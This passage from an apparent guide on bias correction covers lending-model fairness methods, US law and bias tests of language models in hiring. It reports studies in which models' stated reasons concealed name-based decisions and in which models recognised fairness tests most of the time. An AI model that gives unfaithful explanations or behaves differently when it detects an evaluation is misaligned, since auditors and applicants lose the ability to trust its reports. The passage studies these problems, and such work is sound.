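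Reweighting, which Kamiran and Calders proposed in 2012, changes how much each past applicant counts in training, so that group and outcome are no longer related. Each combination of group and outcome gets the weight

$$w = \frac{P(\text{group}) \times P(\text{outcome})}{P(\text{group and outcome})}$$

Of the lender's 2,000 applicants, half belong to A and half would repay. If group and outcome were unrelated, a quarter of all applicants would be repayers in A. The actual share is 600 of 2,000, or 0.30, so each repayer in A gets a weight of 0.25/0.30, or 0.83. Defaulters in B get the same weight. Defaulters in A and repayers in B each make up 0.20 of applicants, so they get a weight of 0.25/0.20, or 1.25. In the weighted data, each group has the equivalent of 500 repayers and 500 defaulters.

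The team then trains its usual model. Repayers in B now count 1.5 times as much as defaulters in B, so the model learns odds of repayment for B that are 1.5 times the true ones. For A, the odds shrink by a third. If the inputs reveal an applicant's group, someone in B with an even chance of repaying will score about 60%, and someone in A with the same chance about 40%. If the inputs hardly reveal the group, the weights have little effect on the scores. Either way, the new scores are not reliable as probabilities of repayment.

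*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested reweighting and seven other methods on tasks such as predicting income, credit and reoffending. In 32 tasks with a single protected attribute, reweighting lowered the advantaged group's average selection rate from 48.9% to 44.6% and raised the other group's from 34.8% to 38.5%, narrowing the gap from 14.1 percentage points to 6.1. Some gap usually remains because inputs that predict the outcome, such as income, still differ between the groups.

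### Penalising the gap during training

The reductions method, which Agarwal and colleagues published in 2018, keeps adjusting the weights until the gap is small enough. The team picks a fairness measure and a tolerance, such as 2 points between selection rates. Training then looks for the model with the lowest value of

$$\text{error rate} + \lambda \times (\text{selection rate in A} - \text{selection rate in B})$$

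where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose it is 0.1. One mistake adds 1/2,000 to the error rate. One approval in A adds 1/1,000 to the gap, and a tenth of that costs as much as 0.2 mistakes. An approval in B saves the same amount. These are the costs for each kind of applicant, counted in mistakes.

| Applicant | Cost of approving | Cost of rejecting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayer in A | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
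| Defaulter in A | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Repayer in B | −0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Defaulter in B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The method gives ordinary training software a label and a weight for each person. The label is the decision with the lower loss, and the weight is the difference between the two decisions' losses. Here the weights are in the same 1.5 to 1 ratio as in reweighting. Reweighting stops after one round, but the reductions method trains a model, measures the gap, raises or lowers the penalty, and trains again. If the penalty rose above 0.5, rejecting a repayer in A would have a lower loss than approving them, and the method would change that person's label to "reject". To aim for equal opportunity instead, the team would apply the penalty only to repayers.

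Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that the main version, with all its retraining, took roughly ten times as long as training the underlying model once. It also produces a random mixture of the models from different rounds, so an applicant could be approved for a loan on one attempt and refused on the next. A simpler version tries a fixed set of penalties and keeps the best single model, which is easier to defend to a refused applicant.

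The method needs each person's group only during training, so the lender does not have to know new applicants' groups. But the model can then favour B only through proxies, so it will tend to approve people whose files look typical of B, including some members of A, and will do little for members of B whose files look typical of A.

### Moving a threshold, and who pays for it

Threshold adjustment changes the score that B's applicants need, but not the model. The lender lowers that score until 120 more people in B get loans. Both groups then have a selection rate of 56%, which satisfies demographic parity. If half of the 120 would repay, the lender now approves 380 repayers and 180 defaulters in B. Accuracy stays at 80%, because the lender has corrected 60 wrong refusals and made 60 more bad loans. But B's true positive rate rises to 95% and its false positive rate to 30%, while A's stay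 at 80% and 20%, so the system no longer satisfies equalized odds.

Accuracy doesn't change here because each of those applicants was as likely to repay as to default. Approving someone whose chance of repaying is $q$ adds $1-2q$ mistakes on average. That is zero at 50% and 0.2 at 40%, so approving 120 people with a 40% chance would add 24 mistakes and lower overall accuracy to 78.8%. Small corrections therefore often reduce accuracy only slightly, but each further point reduces it more than the last.

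Accuracy also doesn't show who is made worse off. Suppose, as before, that a repaid loan earns €1,000 and a default loses €2,000, and that half of the applicants just above A's threshold would repay. The lender can reach equal selection rates in several ways.

| Change | Selection rate in A and B | Creditworthy applicants affected | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% and 44% | none | €400,000 |
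| 120 more approvals in B | 56% and 56% | 60 in B gain a loan | €340,000 |
| 60 more approvals in B, 60 fewer in A | 50% and 50% | 30 in B gain a loan, 30 in A lose one | €400,000 |
| 120 fewer approvals in A | 44% and 44% | 60 in A lose a loan | €460,000 |

Accuracy is 80% in every row, so the last three rows would look equally good in a report that gave only accuracy and the gap. But the most profitable choice helps nobody in B. When the lender approves 120 more people in B, it gives up €60,000, and 60 people take on a loan they will fail to repay, which can damage their credit record for years. When it splits the change between the groups, creditworthy applicants in A are harmed instead.

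### Levelling down

Philosophers call that last choice levelling down, which means reaching equality by taking something from the better-off group without giving anything to the other. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that only a person who values equality above everything else, or who expects indirect benefits, can defend it. For example, suspending instant approvals for everyone until they work for group B could give a bank a reason to fix them sooner. But permanent levelling down is hard to justify for something people need, such as a loan or a diagnosis.

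Earlier studies found levelling down in systems that process images and text, but Chen and colleagues did not find it in tabular data, which most scoring systems use. Across 256 combinations of method and task, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64% and fell in 3%, while the advantaged group's fell in 52%. Chen and colleagues call this pattern zero-sum. They also count a higher false positive rate as a benefit to a group, which is doubtful when a false positive is a loan that ends in default.

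They then applied the strongest of the eight methods to the disadvantaged group only. That group kept its gains, the other group lost nothing, and the overall selection rate was about one point higher than when they applied the method to everyone. This resembles the table row with 120 more approvals in B, and it works only where an organisation can approve more people. A hospital with a fixed number of nurses, for example, can give a place to one patient only by taking it from another.

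A good impact ratio can also hide a change that harms every group. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* gives an example from Lending Club, a US online lender. Before correction, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest income group as for the highest. After correction the ratio was 0.97, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from under 4% overall, although only 20% defaulted. A lender that watched only the ratio would have missed this roughly tenfold rise in refusals. The fairness correction caused only part of the rise. The software had also switched to a goal that gives defaulters as a group the same weight as repayers, however rare defaults are, and the study did not separate the two effects.

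### Separate thresholds in US law

In the United States, a separate threshold for each race or sex is the legally riskiest way to close a gap. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cutoffs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to "race-norming", in which employment agencies ranked applicants only against others of the same race. The same act wrote disparate impact into Title VII, so Congress apparently expected employers to repair or replace an unfair test rather than adjust its results for each group.

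Lenders face a similar limit, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids them to treat applicants differently by race or sex. The main exception was for special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders could design for groups with documented disadvantages. Cooley notes that the federal rule that ended the effects test in July 2026 also added prohibitions and conditions for these programmes. Two organisations sued on 29 October to reverse both changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them.

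Reweighting and the reductions method can produce a single rule that applies to every applicant, which makes them legally safer than separate thresholds. They may still carry some legal risk, because the Justice Department has objected to race-neutral steps meant to change the racial balance.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Many different models are equally accurate, so engineers can search for a less discriminatory alternative. The lender's model makes 400 mistakes on 2,000 applicants. Another model could make 400 mistakes about entirely different people, and the two would then disagree about 800 applicants, or 40%. Suppose the second model relies more on rent payments than on postcode, and approves 540 people in A and 470 in B. It can still be right 80% of the time, but its impact ratio is 0.87 instead of 0.79.

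Such models are easy to find because training involves chance. The software draws a random sample of the data, processes it in random order and often starts from random settings, so each run produces a slightly different model. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that, with some effort, a company can almost certainly find a model that is about as accurate as its first one and has less disparate impact. The improvement may still be too small to matter.

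To run the search, the team sets the lowest accuracy it would accept and trains many models with different random seeds, inputs and settings. Some of these models can use reweighting or the reductions method. The team keeps the model with the smallest gap among those that meet the accuracy minimum, then tests it once on new people, as it should after any choice among many versions.

Critics object that such a search has no natural end. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, answer with a stopping rule. The company stops when

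$$\text{expected reduction in the gap from one more model} \le \frac{\text{cost of training one model}}{\text{value of reducing the gap by one point}}$$

If training a model costs €100 and the lender values narrowing the gap by one point at €10,000, the lender stops once it expects the next model to narrow the gap by no more than 0.01 points. The lender cannot know this expected reduction exactly, so the method calculates an upper limit from the models trained so far. The limit holds with high probability even though the lender checks it after every model. Returns shrink quickly because, if each run is an independent draw, the 61st model has a 1 in 61 chance of being the best yet. On public credit and housing data, the gains fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and in several cases they were tiny after fewer than 10.

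With this record, a lender could show a court that further retraining would have been pointless. But the limit applies only to the training procedure the lender chose. The lender can't learn what a better label would do from a thousand runs with the same inputs and label. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its case study, recommends also comparing different families of model.

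The law is vague about how much a company must spend or give up. Hays and colleagues quote the US housing department, which said in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs" and in 2023 that some added cost does not rule out an alternative. The duty has also narrowed. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that the end of the effects test matters most for credit cards, personal loans and much car finance, while mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

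### Comparisons of the methods

For several years, researchers published new methods that seemed to do better than separate thresholds. Cruz and Hardt argued that many of the comparisons were unfair, because the methods started from models of different quality or left different gaps in error rates between groups. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets of US survey data and compared the methods' accuracy at equal gaps. Setting separate thresholds on the most accurate model matched or beat every other method. This is expected in theory, because adjusting a model's thresholds is close to the best possible way to equalise error rates when its scores are close to the best possible.

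In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) tested seven bias-reduction methods on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attributes, drawn from 44 datasets. They trained 5,440 models, including uncorrected ones for comparison. No method was consistently best. Many corrections changed a measure by 0.01 or less, and where fairness clearly improved, accuracy often fell.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Cruz and Hardt tuned their models carefully and had at least 49,000 records in each dataset. Simson and colleagues applied threshold adjustment to plain logistic regression, and their smallest dataset had only 118 records. Their results are therefore the better guide to what happens when an engineer applies a standard method to whatever data is available, while Cruz and Hardt's results better show what threshold adjustment can achieve with good scores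 and many people in each group.

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, separate thresholds narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 points. Most of the failures came from very small groups. One test set contained a single Native American defendant, whose result could determine the whole measured gap. With groups of fewer than 30 people excluded, the gap narrowed in 13 of the 14 cases. Where the gap had started under 5 points, the correction widened it in three of four cases. Four cases are few, but the result makes sense because a correction based on noisy estimates can easily introduce an error larger than the original gap.

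The loss of accuracy varied widely. On data about law students, the gap shrank by 96% to 97% in each of three models. Accuracy fell by 1 percentage point in one model and by about 15 and 16 points in the others, although part of that loss came from the same change of goal as in the Lending Club example.

Thresholds also did well for models trained on synthetic data, which a program generates to protect the privacy of the people in the original records. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) found that methods applied after training beat methods applied to the data in 72.8% of 11,088 comparisons, though by a small margin on average. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that on real tables of data, the older methods consistently did better than a language model given a careful prompt and well-chosen examples, so asking a language model to make the predictions is not yet a good substitute.

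A team with reliable scores, enough people in each group and legal permission to use group membership should probably try separate thresholds for each group first, since they take little effort and are easy to undo. US employers and lenders usually may not use race or sex this way, and will do better to include reweighted models in a search for a less discriminatory alternative.

### Gains that disappear on new data

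A correction can work on the data used to make it and fail on new people. The risk is particularly high with random forests, which combine many decision trees and can nearly memorise their training records. In the threshold study, a random forest that predicted health care use had a gap of about 9 points between racial groups. Setting the thresholds on the training records increased the gap to 25 points for new people, while setting them on records held back from training reduced it to about 4. Teams therefore need separate datasets for training the model, setting the thresholds and running the final test.

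A bias correction can also fail when a model is used in a new place. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained income models on Californians and tested them in 11 other states. The model with adjusted thresholds missed its target for equal error rates in all 11.

Some fairness measures hold up better than others when base rates change. Suppose a large factory closes and the share of B's applicants who would repay falls from 40% to 30%. With the lowered threshold, B's selection rate drops from 56% to 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 30%, or 49.5%, so it no longer equals A's. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that equal error rates would have lasted, provided that repayers and defaulters in each group still look the way they did before. A recession may well break that condition, for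 example by lowering the incomes of people who still repay.

### Harm to subgroups

Correcting bias on one attribute can worsen it on another. Suppose group B has 500 men and 500 women, and the lender originally approves 280 of the men and 160 of the women. If the people just below the threshold are mostly men, the 120 extra approvals might go to 100 men and 20 women. B's selection rate now equals A's, but the gap between men and women within B has grown from 24 percentage points to 40.

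Chen and colleagues cite earlier research that found this side effect in practice. The team should therefore repeat the whole test after any correction, including the combinations of attributes named in the test plan. It can also add those combinations to the constraint if they are large enough.

### Fairlearn and AIF360

Engineers rarely have to write these methods themselves. The two best-known toolkits are Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, and AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), which began at IBM. Both are free and open source.

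| | Fairlearn | AIF360 |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Standard performance measures broken down by group, and common fairness measures | About 70 fairness measures |
| Before training | Removing the correlation between inputs and the protected attribute | Reweighting and several ways of altering the inputs |
| During training | Both versions of the reductions method | Several methods, including adversarial debiasing |
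| After training | Separate thresholds by group | Equalized odds adjustment and reject option classification |

Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to infer people's group from the first model's predictions, and penalises the first model whenever the second is correct. Reject option classification changes decisions only for people whose scores are close to the threshold, in favour of the disadvantaged group.

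Fairlearn is the simpler choice for a team that wants to adjust thresholds or use the reductions method, while AIF360 is better for a team that wants to compare many approaches. Both evaluate a model at a single point in time, so neither replaces a monitoring system.

Many tools of this kind fall out of use. In *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025) found 62 open-source fairness tools, but only 32% had any code changes within the past year. Fairlearn still works with recent software. The threshold study of September 2026 ran Fairlearn 0.13.0 with version 1.9.1 of scikit-learn, the standard Python library for such models. AIF360 has more methods to maintain, and some depend on extra packages. Before relying on either toolkit, a team should check when the method it needs last changed and run that method's examples with the library versions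 the team uses.

Default settings need checking too. Fairlearn's threshold tool sometimes picks between two thresholds at random for the same applicant, because no fixed threshold would meet the constraint exactly. In the threshold study, identical runs gave different results until the tool had a fixed random seed. A fixed seed makes a test repeatable, but chance still decides some applications, and a lender would struggle to explain that to the people it refused.

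## Testing and correcting language models

The lender's scoring model does one job and returns one number, so the lender can count approvals by group and adjust the approval threshold. A language model returns text, which can vary between runs of the same request, and a company may use one model to screen CVs, draft letters and answer customers. Engineers usually rent the model from another company, so they often can't retrain it or see its internal calculations. They can only test a particular use, meaning one version of the model with one set of instructions and one kind of input.

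What to test for depends on how the model will be used. A model that screens CVs can make unequal decisions about equally qualified people. A model that writes stories or job adverts can produce stereotypes, such as nurses who are always women. A model that answers questions on a help line can give worse answers in Tamil than in English, or to people who write in a dialect. A model that explains the news can have a political slant, which counts as bias when people with some political views get worse help than others. Researchers have studied unequal decisions the most, especially in hiring.

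### A paired test of 1,000 CVs

Suppose an employer wants to know whether names affect its screening model. The employer submits each of 1,000 CVs twice, once under name A and once under name B, with everything else identical.

| | Invited as B | Rejected as B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited as A | 242 | 70 | 312 |
| Rejected as A | 38 | 650 | 688 |
| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

The 892 CVs that got the same decision both times contribute nothing to the gap. If names made no difference, the other 108 should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they are from an even split, where $b$ and $c$ are the numbers invited only as A and only as B:

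$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(70-38)^2}{108} = 9.5$$

Chance alone would produce a value this high about once in 500 tests (p is about 0.002). *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) uses a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. That version gives 8.9 here and leads to the same conclusion. The z-test for separate groups of applicants would have missed the effect, with a z of only 1.6, because it doesn't account for each CV being compared with itself.

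The impact ratio is 280/312, or 0.90, so the result passes the four-fifths rule even though the name has a real effect. That rule allows some difference between groups of real applicants, whose qualifications may differ. In a paired test, the qualifications are identical, so there is no job-related reason for any gap. A decision that depends on the name also looks more like disparate treatment than disparate impact.

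Some of the 108 changes may be noise. The employer finds out how many by submitting each CV again under the same name. If 60 decisions change even though the name hasn't, the model is unstable, but instability alone would be unlikely to produce a split as uneven as 70 to 38.

When a test compares more than two groups, the spread between the highest and lowest group should be compared with the spread across the same number of repeated runs. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) report that their own first draft mistakenly compared the spread of six groups with the difference between two repeated runs. Even if names have no effect, the spread of six results is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two.

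One name also can't represent a whole group. The employer should use dozens of names for each group and remember that names can signal social class as well as race.

### Which groups the models favour

Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented applicants based on 6,006 real job adverts. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, invited applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap in the earlier field experiment with 108 large US employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. The study is weak evidence about older models in general because it included only one model from 2023, but its results for the later ones are more convincing.

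Newer models may have smaller gaps between groups. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. None of its 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, applicants with Black-sounding names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference barely distinguishable from zero. Morla and colleagues also found small effects in hiring, and wherever an effect remained significant after correction, White men's names scored lowest.

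A study in Singapore suggests otherwise. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) removed names from CVs and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups. Across 18 models, CVs with details typical of Chinese and Caucasian men did best, and those with details typical of Malay and Indian women did worst. In head-to-head comparisons with a neutral CV, the gap in win rates between the best and worst groups averaged 6.5 percentage points. Some of the added details, such as membership of a robotics club, may indicate ability. But when only the language differed, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models the researchers checked.

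The direction of bias therefore seems to depend on the country and on how the CV reveals the applicant's group. The wording of the job advert may matter too. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) notes that most studies find a preference for women, but describes one in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of adverts in male-dominated fields.

A model can also show no average gap between groups while its individual decisions are unstable. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) compared surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Tribes with other surnames on four models whose weights anyone can download. They found no significant difference overall, but GPT-OSS-120B gave the same IT worker's CV 78 points under one surname and 55 under another. The researchers picked out such cases afterwards, and some favoured one group and some the other, so they suggest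 instability more than bias against one group.

The order of the candidates often matters more than their names. When Roy and colleagues asked models to choose between two CVs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked the stronger one less than half the time when it came first. But in Vohra and Ravikiran's study, models slightly favoured whoever came first. A test that compares candidates side by side should therefore put each name in every position equally often.

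A test that asks only for a yes-or-no answer can also miss bias that a score would show. When Roy and colleagues deleted three required qualifications from one software engineer's CV, MiniMax-M3's average score for it fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted it every time. If changing the applicant's name had lowered the score by the same amount, a yes-or-no test on that CV would not have detected the effect.

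### Karvonen and Marks: bias that simple prompts had hidden

A model can pass a paired test and then fail when the prompt looks more like an employer's real one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) varied the names and pronouns on real CVs of IT workers and asked eight models whether to interview each candidate. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open-weight models. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, one of which explicitly forbade favouring historically disadvantaged groups.

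With simple prompts, the instructions appeared to work. The gap between Black and White candidates was under 2 points in all four open-weight models and close to zero in the commercial ones. The researchers then added Meta's name, the job's locations and text about the company's culture from its careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

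Across the main experiments, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Asking the commercial models to reason before they answered removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Details from General Motors and Palantir had similar effects to those from Meta. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference, so those passages do not explain the gap.

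The selection rate may be part of the explanation. With simple prompts, the open-weight models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates, so there were few borderline cases in which a name could change the decision. When the prompts included realistic details, the models accepted 40% to 83%. An employer that interviews one applicant in ten should test its model at that rate.

The models' written reasons did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name and pronouns, and none of the explanations mentioned race or gender. In one case, both explanations mentioned a government background and dated formatting, but the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker". An engineer who read either explanation alone would have found it reasonable.

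The researchers then tried to remove the information about race and gender inside the open-weight models. As a language model processes text, it represents each piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. They averaged the activations for texts about White people and for texts about Black people. The difference between the averages, after scaling, gave a direction $u$ associated with race. For each new activation $v$, they measured its position along that direction and moved it to the midpoint $b$ between the two averages:

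$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

If activations for texts about White people average 3 along this direction and those for texts about Black people average 1, the midpoint is 2. The edit sets every activation's value along the direction to 2 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender, at every layer of the model.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below 1. It was built from simple invented texts but worked on real CVs. It also worked when the CVs had no names and the only hint of race was an alumni group from either a historically Black university or a mostly White one.

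Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. More worryingly, Gemma-3 12B accepted 67.0% of candidates in the realistic setting after the edit, up from 53.5%. Closing the gaps would not normally raise the average that much, so the edit probably changed other parts of the decision too.

The study covers only Black and White candidates and men and women, and its prompts did not include detailed job descriptions. The models it tested are now old. Vohra and Ravikiran's results suggest that newer ones may do better, but they used minimal prompts, the kind that hid the bias in this study. Until someone repeats the experiment on current models, employers should test with their own full prompts.

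### Question benchmarks such as BBQ

Earlier tests of language models mostly used short questions. In BBQ, a benchmark from 2021, a model might be told that an older man and a younger man asked for help with a phone, then be asked which of them is bad with technology. The right answer is that there is no way to know from the text. A model that picks the older man is relying on a stereotype. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, from the same period, check whether a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a similar one without the stereotype. These benchmarks are still an easy way to find crude stereotypes.

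A good score on a bias quiz predicts little about a model's decisions, because the model can learn to answer "can't be determined" and still rate one applicant above another. Morla and colleagues argue that a model can give fair answers and still make unfair decisions, though their experiments didn't show this in the way they had predicted. Karvonen and Marks's results are stronger evidence. If a simple hiring test can't predict how a model will behave with a more realistic hiring prompt, a quiz on an unrelated subject such as phones is unlikely to do better.

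Models can also often identify a fairness test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their own earlier requests and asked what each had been for. The models identified the request as a fairness test 89% of the time when the candidates differed only in name, but only 2% of the time when they also differed in quality. The models ranked otherwise identical candidates as equal whether they differed in name or only in a hobby, so those ties don't show how the models treat race. A better test uses CVs of varying quality and assigns names so that each group gets equally strong ones.

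### Stereotypes, languages and dialects

To test for stereotypes, a team can generate several hundred texts from the same prompt and count, for example, how often the engineer is a man. Subtler differences are harder to measure. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly a million CV summaries from four models and found that the applicant's name hardly affected their average length or tone. However, a classifier flagged some large differences in how much initiative the applicant seemed to have. In one pair, it gave a score of 0.08 to a summary that mentioned the ability to direct staff and 0.90 to one that mentioned staff management. Many readers would barely notice that difference, so people should check a sample of what such a classifier flags.

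Uneven quality is easier to test if the questions have known answers. Suppose a benefits office has native speakers write the same 300 questions in English and Spanish, and its chatbot answers 276 (92%) correctly in English and 246 (82%) in Spanish. McNemar's test works here too, because the questions are the same in both languages. The office could try another model, or send Spanish questions to staff until the chatbot is as accurate in Spanish as in English.

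Changing the names in a text will not reveal bias against the way it is written. Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rao and colleagues in which models rated Indian interview transcripts lower than British ones because of features of the language. Roy and colleagues report that, in the same study, changing the names in the Indian transcripts made no significant difference. A team should therefore test its model on the ways its users write, including dialects and second-language English.

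### Political slant

AI companies have published their own tests of political slant. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the tested model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30% better than earlier models. Strongly worded liberal questions distorted the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

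OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. But the estimate covers all answers, including those about recipes and code, so it is a poor measure of how the model handles politics.

Anthropic tests models for political bias by giving them pairs of requests from opposing political sides and checking whether both get the same help. By its own scoring, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed 95% of the time, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%, according to *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness*. Claude models did the grading, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade 250 prompts as a check. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes called a pair even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic acknowledges that there is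 no agreed way to define or measure political bias (Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025).

Political questionnaires are a weaker measure. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave the Political Compass quiz to eight open-weight models in 14 languages. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but their positions shifted with the instructions, the language and the answer format.

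Bias tests also need to count refusals, or they will miss cases where a model refuses unequally. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models pairs of legally equivalent scenarios about different countries. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of pairs.

President Trump's order of July 2025 requires U.S. federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo of 11 December, explains how to apply the order. Vendors seeking federal contracts must measure and disclose political bias (Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their internal rules (Government Executive, 2025). In May, the Department of Energy (2026)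 sent its buyers a letter on the requirements.

The order is not neutral about what counts as ideology. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) points out that the order lists "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the ideological biases or social agendas to keep out. A vendor's model could satisfy a buyer who shares that view and still seem slanted to other users. Publishing the test questions, with results for each political side, would at least let the buyer and other users check the vendor's claim of neutrality.

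Engineers can also measure bias by asking users whether answers seem slanted. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research in which people saw a left-leaning slant in popular models, and a small change to the prompt produced answers that more of them trusted. But users may trust an inaccurate answer, because treating a settled fact as disputed can make an answer seem balanced.

### Corrections and how they fail

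| Correction | What the team must be able to change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions against bias | The prompt | Can fail when other parts of the prompt change |
| Removing names | The input | Other details reveal the group |
| Fine-tuning | The model, directly or through its maker | Can reverse a gap instead of closing it |
| Editing activations | The model's internal calculations | Can alter other decisions |
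| Limiting the use | The work process | Takes staff time, and staff may follow the model |

Adding instructions to the prompt takes little effort, so it is a reasonable first step. But gaps in the Karvonen and Marks study still reached 15 points for some combinations of model, instruction and company details. The team should repeat its paired test after any change to the prompt, even new text about the company. Asking the model for its reasons is also unreliable. In Tan and colleagues' study, it narrowed the gap for some models and widened it for others, and the average gap rose slightly.

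Models can still identify an applicant's ethnicity after an employer removes names. Tan and colleagues' models did so almost perfectly, and the languages an applicant spoke were enough. An employer can also remove hobbies and languages that have nothing to do with the job, but some proxies for ethnicity will remain.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. Gao and colleagues suspect that the companies' later training caused the reversal they found. OpenAI's models first favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 points, then Black-sounding names by 0.61, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear gap. They did not test the cause, but the sequence looks like overcorrection followed by a better balance. A team that fine-tunes a model should treat a gap in either direction as a failure, because denying a White applicant an interview over his name is also unfair.

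Editing activations has the best results against realistic prompts, but a team that rents a commercial model can't do it. Any team can limit what it uses the model for. For example, the model could list each applicant's qualifications, and a recruiter could make the decision. This use still needs testing. When Roy and colleagues deleted required qualifications from CVs, the models detected between 26% and 87% of the deletions. But recruiters can check a list against the CV much more easily than they can check whether a score of 78 is fair. They should see the list without a recommendation, because biased recommendations can sway the people who review them.

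### Agents that act over several steps

When one model's output becomes another's input, bias can change form. Nghiem and colleagues had one model summarise CVs and another judge the applicants. When given the original CVs, the judge scored some racial and gender groups consistently higher. When it was given only the summary's final sentence, which assessed the applicant's fit, the group differences nearly disappeared, but individual decisions depended more on the name. The share of name pairs that received different decisions rose from 5.6% to 8.8% with one judge and from 2.9% to 10.2% with another.

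This system would have passed an audit that compared only group averages. Giving the judge the full summary reduced the share to 4.4% for both judges, so later steps should receive the facts as well as the assessment. Running the same CV twice under the same name, which requires no data on race or sex, also flagged about three-quarters of the cases where a different name caused a large change in wording.

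Longer chains of agents may amplify a preference. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) had four agents in a row divide probabilities among three people of different ages, sexes and races, with each agent reading the earlier agents' reasoning. The probabilities became more unequal along the chain, and giving the agents different roles did not stop this. But the main measure only shows how strongly the agents prefer one person. It rises by half when the probabilities change from 60%, 20% and 20% to 70%, 20% and 10%, whichever group benefits. The researchers also reported preferences for younger people, women and Black people, in models that are now old.

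*The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) found that communication between agents more than tripled stereotyping in the worst case. Dense or competitive communication generally made the bias worse.

There is much less evidence about agents that use real tools. *AgentFairBench* let models request more information before deciding but never provided it, and each decision was a single call to the model. Its measure of those requests is still useful, because an agent that asks one group for more documents puts an extra burden on that group even if it eventually approves everyone.

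A team can test its own agent in a copy of the system with fake accounts. It gives the agent the same task under different names, several times each, and clears the agent's memory between runs. It then compares the agent's searches, document requests, referrals to staff and final decisions across names. If these differ, the team can replay a saved run and change the name at only one step to help find where the difference begins.

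## Testing and correcting vehicles and robots

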